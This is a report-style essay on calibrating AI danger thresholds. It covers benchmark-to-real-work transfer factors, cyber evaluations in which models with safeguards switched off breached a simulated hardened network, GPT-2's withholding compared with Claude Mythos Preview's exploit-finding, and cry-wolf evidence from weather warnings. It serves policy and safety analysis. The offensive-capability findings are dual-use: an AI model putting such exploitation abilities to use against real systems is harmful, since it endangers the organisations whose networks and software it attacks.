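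The simulation was still easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, whereas a real company's staff might notice strange logins and shut the intruder out. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, but this is the right choice for measuring ability, since someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too.

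Active defenders would matter less if attacks stayed this cheap. If defenders stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average to succeed once, at a total cost of about $3,400. Breaching one particular company would cost more, because defenders who had just caught one attempt would be watching for the next. But an attacker who didn't mind which company they breached could move on to another.

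OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns a model that can break into many well-defended real systems. The institute thinks the result supports that rating for both models. GPT-6 Astra had also found unknown flaws in a real browser and a real operating system, where the transfer problem hardly arises. Good defenders might still cut the models' success a lot, but a developer who applied a discount of 5 or 18 to these results would be taking a serious risk.

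A discount can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. Real companies are better protected, which was a fair reason to discount that result, but within eight months two models had beaten the hardened network. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never beaten that network.

### How early the alarms are

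If $k$ stays constant, a false alarm comes too early by the doubling time $T$ multiplied by $\log_2(1/k)$. The best value for $T$ depends on which years one counts. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 131-day figure has a 95% range of 107 to 161 days. The 89-day figure is less certain because it is based on fewer models, but it describes the recent pace.

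| Gap ($1/k$) | Lead if $T$ is 89 days | Lead if $T$ is 131 days | Lead if $T$ is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 18 | 12 months | 18 months | 29 months |
| 33 | 15 months | 22 months | 35 months |

The rows for 5 and 18 use the contractor comparison to illustrate the gap, and the last row uses Naam's ratio for OpenAI. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of the gap, even large disagreements about $k$ move the date by less than one might expect. At 131 days per doubling, assuming that benchmarks exaggerate 33-fold rather than 5-fold changes the date by about a year.

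Errors in the benchmark horizon also change when an alarm is raised. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that would move an alarm about five months earlier or later.

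The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, which is only partly true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to the one METR assumed. The formula should work reasonably well for a threshold of many hours, but it will overstate the delay if the real-work horizon is still below 30 minutes.

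A more serious difficulty is that $k$ may not stay constant. If benchmark scores improve faster than performance on real work, the delay depends on how fast performance on real work improves. With an 18-fold gap and a real-work horizon that doubles only every seven months, the danger arrives after 29 months, however quickly benchmark scores rise.

The evidence is mixed on whether real-world capability grows more slowly than benchmark scores. In METR's study with maintainers, the approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the leading models of their day. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. Kwa and colleagues found no such difference in growth between messy and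 tidy tasks.

OpenAI's own figures point to fairly fast progress on real work. Its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. If success falls with task length as steeply as in the messiness calculation, the horizon grew about 3.4 times in seven months. That is a doubling every four months, close to METR's doubling time of 131 days. The estimate would be wrong if staff had handed over easier tasks in October than in March, but people usually give harder jobs to a tool that has improved. The gap between benchmark scores and real work therefore seems more likely to be roughly constant than to be widening quickly, at least for this kind of work.

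Progress may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR measured this on Epoch's benchmark index, so the result doesn't translate directly into time horizons. If it did, and the doubling time fell from 131 days to about 65, a 5- to 18-fold gap would close in 5 to 9 months.

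### A different factor for each threshold

Together, the measurements suggest that assuming full transfer is nearly always wrong for autonomous research and software work when the standard is an experienced employee's work. A threshold for such work that relied on this assumption would typically trigger alarms 10 to 22 months early at METR's 131-day doubling time, and 7 to 15 months early at the faster pace. Some of these would count as early alarms, but others would be plainly false for well over a year, long enough for a government to act on them and for people to notice that nothing had happened.

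The model that set off the alarm may never become dangerous. The company's later models cross the threshold instead, unless someone finds a much better way to use the old one. Safeguards the company built for the first model will still be useful for later ones, but a public claim that the first model was dangerous will remain false.

Whether a threshold for AI research produces false alarms also depends on its wording. A model with a $k$ of 1/18 can speed up a research team by doing hundreds of small jobs, even though it is far from replacing the team. METR found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic in the same month that Epoch found no model fit to do its employees' work. On that evidence, an alarm about replacing researchers would have been false, but one about accelerating them might have been correct.

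In cybersecurity, assuming full transfer looks much closer to the truth. OpenAI took its precaution about Astra less than four weeks before finding that the model met the threshold, a far shorter interval than any gap in the table would imply. There is no reliable figure for biology. The trial suggests that the alarms of mid-2025 were false for complete beginners, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that they were about a year early.

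No single transfer factor could cover every kind of task. The METR author reports that models' horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that their horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because their vision is poor. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. A developer that averaged such results into one $k$ would raise false alarms about physical and visual tasks and miss real dangers in tasks that need only a keyboard.

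A developer could instead set the range for each threshold from the closest real work it can safely measure. For cyberattacks, that means testing models on real software and defended networks, and the developer should keep $k$ at or near 1 until such tests show otherwise. For AI research, it can use its own staff's tasks, as OpenAI has begun to do. For biological weapons, it would need to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, more people and some participants who already have laboratory training. By the time the results are available, the company will probably have released a stronger model, and it will still have to decide about that model without knowing $u$.

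## GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the model to deceive others. That harm did not appear. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at breaking into computers, and Anthropic had much better evidence for its concern than OpenAI had in 2019. If false alarms make people discount later warnings, the one about GPT-2 should have weakened the warning about Mythos.

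### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a few opening lines, it could often continue them coherently for a page. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was "not releasing the trained model" because of concerns about malicious uses. It published a much smaller version instead.

OpenAI's announcement did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", though many people remember it that way and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes those words to OpenAI. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss what such models might do.

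OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It reported GPT-2's results on ordinary language benchmarks, but no tests of those uses. On one benchmark, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. OpenAI also estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

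### What the alarm rested on

The decision came largely from staff being startled when they tried the model. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral study of how AI researchers share risky work, draws on interviews with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. One senior member of the company remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport around the turn of the year and realizing how good the model had become. Colleagues grew more worried as they saw more samples. Some had already urged the company not to release the model before the November 2018 US midterm elections.

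OpenAI's staff also wanted to set an example. They expected much more capable models within a few years and thought researchers should get used to withholding work before it really mattered. The same senior member told Shevlane that the decision was partly "a symbolic thing". In January 2019, Google researchers listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar system, and OpenAI's staff wanted to shape the discussion before somebody else released such a model without comment.

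OpenAI had no capability threshold or benchmark of harm in 2019, so GPT-2 is only a loose analogue of assuming full transfer. But its staff reasoned similarly when they saw that the model could write convincing text and worried that people could use it to deceive the public on a large scale. A disinformation campaign also needs accounts, an audience and an organizer who finds the software more useful than hired writers. In the formula for expected harm, $N \times P \times h$, convincing text can raise $P$, an attempt's chance of success, but we can infer very little from it about $N$, the number of attempts.

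### Four sizes in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release: it would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2, watching for misuse after each one. MIT Technology Review describes this as a revision of the company's original stance, though later accounts sometimes present it as the plan from the start.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI later corrected its first counts for the three smaller versions of GPT-2, so both sets of figures appear in published sources.

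| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Count OpenAI first gave | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions. In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model trained to write fake news. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team withheld the largest version from the public but released the code for training it. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, sent that version to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names online. He told Shevlane he thought the biggest danger was withholding such models, because researchers then couldn't study them and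 build defenses.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to release it. He had used roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him for free. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, called him to explain the risks but didn't fully persuade him. A researcher at MIRI then told Leahy that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that releasing it would undermine a habit of caution that people would need for later models. Leahy changed his mind at once. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

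Two graduate students at Brown University released a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in August. They had used free computing from Google, and one of them thought that a patient person could do the same for less than $10,000. In September Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen subject or style. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, anyone could already download a comparable model.

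### What OpenAI found out

OpenAI used the delay to commission some of the tests it had not run before February. For its August report, researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles, and 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would, so the figure doesn't describe the model's average output. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

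In November OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model, 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. It treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. That difference shows only that the full model added little to what was already public, not that either model was harmless.

The other findings were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a useful detector might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The full-sized copy from Brown had been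 available for less than three months by then, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

### False alarm, early alarm or experiment

The fear about GPT-2 was partly right. The model could write text that many readers believed, at least when a person chose the best samples. But as far as anyone could tell, hardly anybody wanted to use it for deception, so any warning that it would cause a wave of disinformation was a false alarm.

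The GPT-2 alarm was not early in this report's sense, because it did not come true within months. Later models write much better propaganda, but they are also vastly more capable than GPT-2. If their propaganda were enough to make the alarm early, almost any warning about AI would eventually count as early.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 most closely resembles a precautionary activation. The company acted because it was unsure whether the model was dangerous, and it said so. A decision made on that basis can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. But the public mostly remembered a stronger claim than OpenAI had made, and the same thing happened with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

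Shevlane calls OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 a partial success as an experiment in changing how researchers publish, and estimates that it took about four to seven months longer for a malicious person to be able to download a comparable model. The alarm also made some other companies more careful for a while. AI21 Labs held back its larger model even though it thought people exaggerated the risk of fake news. Nvidia kept its 8.3-billion-parameter model private to avoid bad publicity, according to one of Shevlane's interviewees. Google and Microsoft also withheld some language models over the following year.

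Many researchers were much less impressed. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, thinking the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking media attention. Packt Hub collected tweets from other critics. AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and obstructing science. Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI", since the company got credit for good work, made the work look even better by hiding it, and could talk about saving the world.

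Some people defended OpenAI. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued that researchers have to consider how others will misuse what they release. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, took a middle position that still seems sound. She thought staged release did little good for a model that was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

Shevlane explains why a company struggles to raise an alarm without appearing to boast. A model is usually dangerous because of a new and powerful ability, which also earns researchers credit. OpenAI could hardly call GPT-2 risky without implying that it was impressive, so people suspected hype from the first day, before anyone could know whether the alarm was false.

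### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, after a data leak revealed it in March. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

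The company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

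The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. When Anthropic asked its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 had taken control of one.

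In 2019, OpenAI had shown only that GPT-2 could write well and asked people to imagine the consequences, whereas Anthropic had examples of the dangerous act itself. People could check some of these examples without trusting the company. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found a fix dated March 25 in OpenBSD's list of corrections and confirmed from the code's history that the surrounding lines were about 27 years old.

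An outside test also supported the company. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models". According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges and took over the simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the transfer factor $k$ for real break-ins remained uncertain even though the individual flaws were real.

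### The charge of marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". OpenAI had faced much the same accusation over GPT-2. Four months after Altman's remark, the company announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model was critically dangerous.

Other critics also questioned Anthropic's claims. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* points out that the claim of thousands of serious flaws depended on only 198 manual reviews. The blog post flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticizes Anthropic's 244-page technical report on the model for giving no count of new flaws. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* proposes discounting AI companies' own claims almost entirely.

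Anthropic had something to gain from a frightening announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a little over a week before the June release. But such an announcement attracts attention whether or not the model is dangerous, so the motive isn't evidence either way. It is a good reason to give little weight to Anthropic's word, but not to ignore a 27-year-old flaw that other people have confirmed and fixed.

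### The missing false-positive rate

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a more useful criticism in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. She noted that Anthropic did not compare Mythos with existing security tools or say how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. She also argued that withholding the model made it harder for independent experts to check the company's claims, a complaint similar to one Zellers had made about GPT-2.

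*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, argues that Anthropic had shown people a selection of Mythos's best results. In other researchers' tests, similar models that detected nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. If a model reports 100 real flaws and 10,000 imaginary ones, skilled people still have to do most of the work.

False positives matter more for defense than for attack. A programmer who receives 10,000 false reports has to read them, but an attacker can often run an exploit automatically and see whether it works. The Firefox experiment counted working exploits, so false reports could not inflate its total. The missing false-positive rate therefore weakened the case for Mythos as a defensive tool more than the case that it was dangerous.

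The small number of reviews was less of a concern than how Anthropic chose the cases. The security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of the 198 reviews. If Anthropic had chosen the cases at random, the agreement rate across all the findings would probably be within about four percentage points of that.

Anthropic (2026) has since published figures that partly answer Khlaaf's question. By November 2 its models had reported 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those to be real. That rate is high, but Anthropic hired the firms and gave priority to the most serious findings, so the share of real flaws could be lower among the 83% not reviewed. The firms also counted as real some flaws that somebody had already reported or that the software's maintainers were unlikely to fix. The figures cover all of Anthropic's models.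 Only 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had disclosed were known to have a fix.

Even so, the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, so the original claim is hard to dismiss as invention. Khlaaf's other question, how much better Mythos is than existing tools, is still largely open. Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that Mythos found a single minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no clear advantage over the tools he already had. But curl is unusually well checked, and Stenberg had only seen a report, not used the model himself. He also expected the new AI tools to find huge numbers of flaws in projects that had not yet tried them.

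### Who thought the caution was warranted

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gave one of the clearest endorsements, writing that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, "but in this case I expect their caution is warranted". He thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade for not being able to use the model. Ajder, another commentator in the article that quoted Khlaaf, also thought the claims were substantial and not "security theatre".

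The security specialists whom people often cite in support of Anthropic were mostly describing a general change they had seen for themselves, not judging whether Anthropic should restrict one model. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written reports of flaws had been obvious rubbish some months earlier but had suddenly become real and useful about a month before he spoke. Stenberg said that he was spending hours a day on such reports. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, had argued in late March that AI agents would transform the search for flaws. Their accounts still support the restriction indirectly, since none of them depended on Anthropic's announcement.

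Later tests suggested that the warning was more than company publicity. The UK institute had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

### The release in June

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts the release with the company's position less than three months earlier, when it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model. Someone who knew only the headlines might well have concluded that the danger had never been real or that Anthropic had stopped caring.

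Fable 5 was a newer model than Claude Mythos Preview and had filters that blocked dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this kind once it had better safeguards. Anthropic gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 because it had seen little misuse and others had already published similar models. Anthropic released Fable because it had more confidence in its filters, but it still regarded the underlying abilities as dangerous.

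Whatever its reasons, the American government was paying attention to these models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reports that about a week after the launch, the government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later made both available again.

### Whether GPT-2 weakened the later warning

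GPT-2 came up in the argument over Mythos, but the comparison could help either side. A sceptic can say that AI companies have made this kind of claim before and nothing happened. The Decoder used the same history to make Anthropic's case look stronger, recalling that people in the industry had scoffed at OpenAI and then stressing that there was now real evidence.

Remarks of the first kind would not show that GPT-2 had changed anyone's mind. Someone who already opposes a restriction will naturally cite a famous false alarm, and would probably find another argument if GPT-2 had never existed. The strongest objections to Mythos didn't depend on GPT-2. Khlaaf's question about false positives, for example, would have been just as good if no company had ever raised an alarm before. Showing a real cry-wolf effect would require a case such as an official refusing to act, or a company leaving its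 software unpatched, because of what happened in 2019.

The people who had to decide how to respond to Mythos mostly took it seriously. Large technology companies and a major bank joined the project, and the British government's institute tested the model. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of Anthropic's credibility, because the partners gave up little by joining. They received free use of a powerful tool and could see for themselves whether it worked. A request to stop their own AI development would have been a much harder test.

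Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 and later helped found Anthropic. If the GPT-2 warning had done lasting damage to the credibility of later ones, Anthropic would have been a likely place to see it. But seven years had passed, and few people remember who signed a blog post. Companies had also raised other alarms in between, so even someone who dismissed the warning about Mythos because they were tired of alarms might have been thinking of those.

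A moderate effect could also have gone unnoticed. In the earlier example, losing even a tenth of the later response made a large difference, but nobody could detect a loss of that size in the reaction to Mythos, because we can't observe how people would have reacted if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2.

The two episodes suggest that an earlier loss of credibility does less damage when people can check the evidence behind a later warning, because they rely less on the company's reputation. If half of the response to that warning comes from people who have checked for themselves, the earlier loss does half as much damage.

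Cybersecurity warnings are unusually easy to support with public evidence, because a company can report a flaw privately, wait for a fix and then publish the details. It can't publish proof that its model helps people make a virus, so a warning about biological weapons will depend much more on trust. An earlier false alarm could harm that warning more than the GPT-2 warning seems to have harmed the one about Mythos.

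## Whether repeated false alarms wear out the public and regulators

Two episodes seven years apart are too few to measure how much a single false alarm reduces credibility. Weather forecasters issue far more warnings, and people soon learn whether the storm came, so researchers can look for a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Tornado warnings in the United States are the best-studied case. About three quarters of them are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

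### Tornado warnings

The most worrying evidence is that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that an increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. The study has no data on how people responded to warnings, though, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the analysis didn't account for.

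Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had similarly large effects on casualties. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by warning more or less readily, because the gain from one effect would cancel the loss from the other. If AI alarms worked the same way, slightly raising or lowering a threshold would achieve little, and only better tests would help.

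For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, asked what they had done, and compared the answers with each county's record of false alarms. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate, the odds that someone took any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 39%.

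People did not seem to know how often the warnings in their area were wrong. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the counties had rates above 50%. The official rate predicted whether people acted, but their estimates didn't. People may have learned from past false alarms without being able to say how common they were, or the official rate may reflect some other difference between counties. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

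Their figures still give a rough estimate of $d$, the share of the later response that one false alarm destroys. In a county with ten recent warnings, seven of them false, one more false alarm raises the false share from 70% to about 73%. If 60% of people had been acting on warnings, Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that this would fall to 58.7%, so $d$ is about 2%. The effect on taking shelter was roughly two and a half times as large, which would put $d$ at about 5%.

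A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Participants guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the actual average in their counties was about 88%. The actual rate did not predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely both notice false alarms and take shelter.

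At 95% confidence, the odds of acting fell by at most about 3% per ten points in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, far less than the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found. Both studies relied on what people said they had done, so neither is conclusive.

Other studies also have mixed results. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed a large region and found that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. But *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 people in Japan after a tropical storm in 2023, found no significant effect on what people did, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

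People may also fail to act on warnings they believe. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. The local forecast office had issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, yet the survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond to it. Many had nowhere safe to go. Interviews with survivors can't show what the people who died were thinking, but they are a good reason not to assume that people who stay put have stopped paying attention to warnings.

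### Salting the roads

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that differs between counties. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and a frost on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A cautious AI developer would use the same simple cutoff, cost divided by loss.

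A computer aid advised some groups of students to use salt when the chance of frost reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. The experiment began with 388 students and ran for 60 nights, 18 of them with frost. In the table, a compliance score of 1 means that students' choices matched the advice no more often than the choices of people without it would have matched by chance.

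| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Frosts missed | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 |

The most cautious aid never missed a frost, but the students mostly ignored it. They also ignored the least cautious aid, which missed 11 of the 18 frosts. The most cautious aid's false-alarm rate was only four points higher than that of the aid set at 20%, so the rate itself may not have put them off. An aid that recommends salt on 56 nights out of 60 gives people hardly any information about any particular night. A developer that raises the alarm about nearly every new model would have the same problem.

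When the aid gave only advice, raising its setting from 20% to 30% slightly reduced false alarms but made no significant difference to compliance. But with the aid set at 20%, stating the chance of frost alongside the advice raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and improved the students' decisions.

In an earlier experiment with the same task and 164 students, LeClerc told one group the arithmetic behind the advice and told another that unnecessary salting would be worth it in the long run. Neither explanation increased trust or improved decisions. This suggests that developers may not be able to keep their credibility by explaining that preventing one catastrophe would justify many false alarms.

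Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, measured the cry-wolf effect on a finer scale. Each of their 2,000 participants in the United Kingdom had 500 points, worth £5, and said in each of ten rounds how much they would pay to protect the points from extreme weather. Over the first nine rounds, one group received accurate forecasts, with false alarms in 13% of rounds, while another group had false alarms in 48%. In the tenth round, everyone got an accurate forecast.

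When that forecast was a warning, the group with many false alarms offered an average of 305 points for protection, compared with 330 in the accurate group. The difference is about 8%, or 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers call small. The first group had seen about three more false alarms, so each one reduced the average offer by roughly 2.5%. This is close to the 2% from the tornado interviews, despite entirely different methods. The probability stated in the forecast affected offers far more than the history of false alarms did.

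If $d$ is 2.5%, the cutoff for a public alarm in the main example falls from 3.1% to about 0.9%. Ten false alarms in a row would leave 78% of the original response, compared with 35% if each one destroys a tenth. Some models that had seemed too unlikely to be dangerous would then justify a public warning.

A third group in the experiment, whose forecasts often failed to warn of extreme weather, became more careful. They offered 349 points after a warning, more than the group with accurate forecasts, which casts doubt on the idea that missed dangers make people ignore later warnings. However, Ripberger and colleagues linked tornadoes that forecasters missed to lower trust, so the effect may depend on whether people blame the forecaster.

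### Swine flu in 2009

Public health is a closer parallel to AI because its alarms are rare and expensive. The World Health Organization declared the H1N1 swine flu a pandemic in June 2009, and governments ordered millions of doses of vaccine. Many doses arrived after the main waves of infection had peaked. The disease was much milder than expected, and many countries had large stocks left over. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, a Swiss study, describes a "crisis of public trust" in the bodies that had managed the outbreak.

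In France, the swine flu vaccination campaign may have reduced later uptake of the seasonal flu vaccine. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* reports that seasonal flu vaccination rose by 5% to 9% during the pandemic in five of eight high-risk groups. The next winter it fell in most of the groups, and for most of them it then stayed fairly flat. The study suggests that controversy over the mass swine flu campaign may partly explain this. Some decline was likely anyway, because officials had stopped urging people to have both vaccines.

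British surveys make it harder to blame the false alarm itself, because many people were sceptical before anyone could know how mild the disease would be. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* notes that early in the pandemic, over two thirds of people thought the media were exaggerating and about half agreed that people were making "too much fuss". People who believed that others had exaggerated the danger were less willing to have the vaccine. *Predictors of influenza vaccine uptake* links the poor uptake in Britain to the same belief and to doubts about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness.

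Much of the apparent fatigue after a false alarm may therefore be doubt that was there from the start. That doubt also didn't prevent a strong response the next time. Eleven years later, most British adults accepted a covid vaccine, though by then hospitals were full and people could see the danger for themselves.

### How AI alarms differ

AI companies have raised far fewer alarms than forecasters, so each false one makes up a larger part of the record. Suppose people respond in proportion to the share of past warnings that proved true. If $t$ of $n$ warnings were true, one more false alarm lowers the share from $t/n$ to $t/(n+1)$, and the part of the response that it destroys is

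$$d = 1 - \frac{t/(n+1)}{t/n} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

By the formula, another false alarm would reduce the response by 9% after ten warnings and by 25% after only three. The tornado interviews implied a reduction of about 2% after ten warnings, roughly a quarter of the formula's figure. If people react just as weakly to false alarms about AI, one that follows three earlier alarms would reduce the response by about 6%, and the cutoff would be close to 2%. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the 10% figure was too high for ordinary mistakes.

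AI companies also have products to sell, unlike the National Weather Service. The Swiss study distinguishes between trust in an institution's competence and trust in its motives. A false tornado warning mostly damages trust in competence, although 35% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a warning without good cause, and a few said forecasters had lied. A company whose frightening announcement also advertises its product can lose both kinds of trust. The weather studies may therefore understate the damage from an AI false alarm.

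Most importantly, the public seldom finds out whether an AI alarm was right. People can see whether a tornado followed a warning, but when a company restricts a model because it might help someone make a virus, nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the model would have helped. People can't learn from experience as the participants in the experiments did, so they will probably judge the alarm by what they already thought of the company. This limits the damage a false alarm can do.

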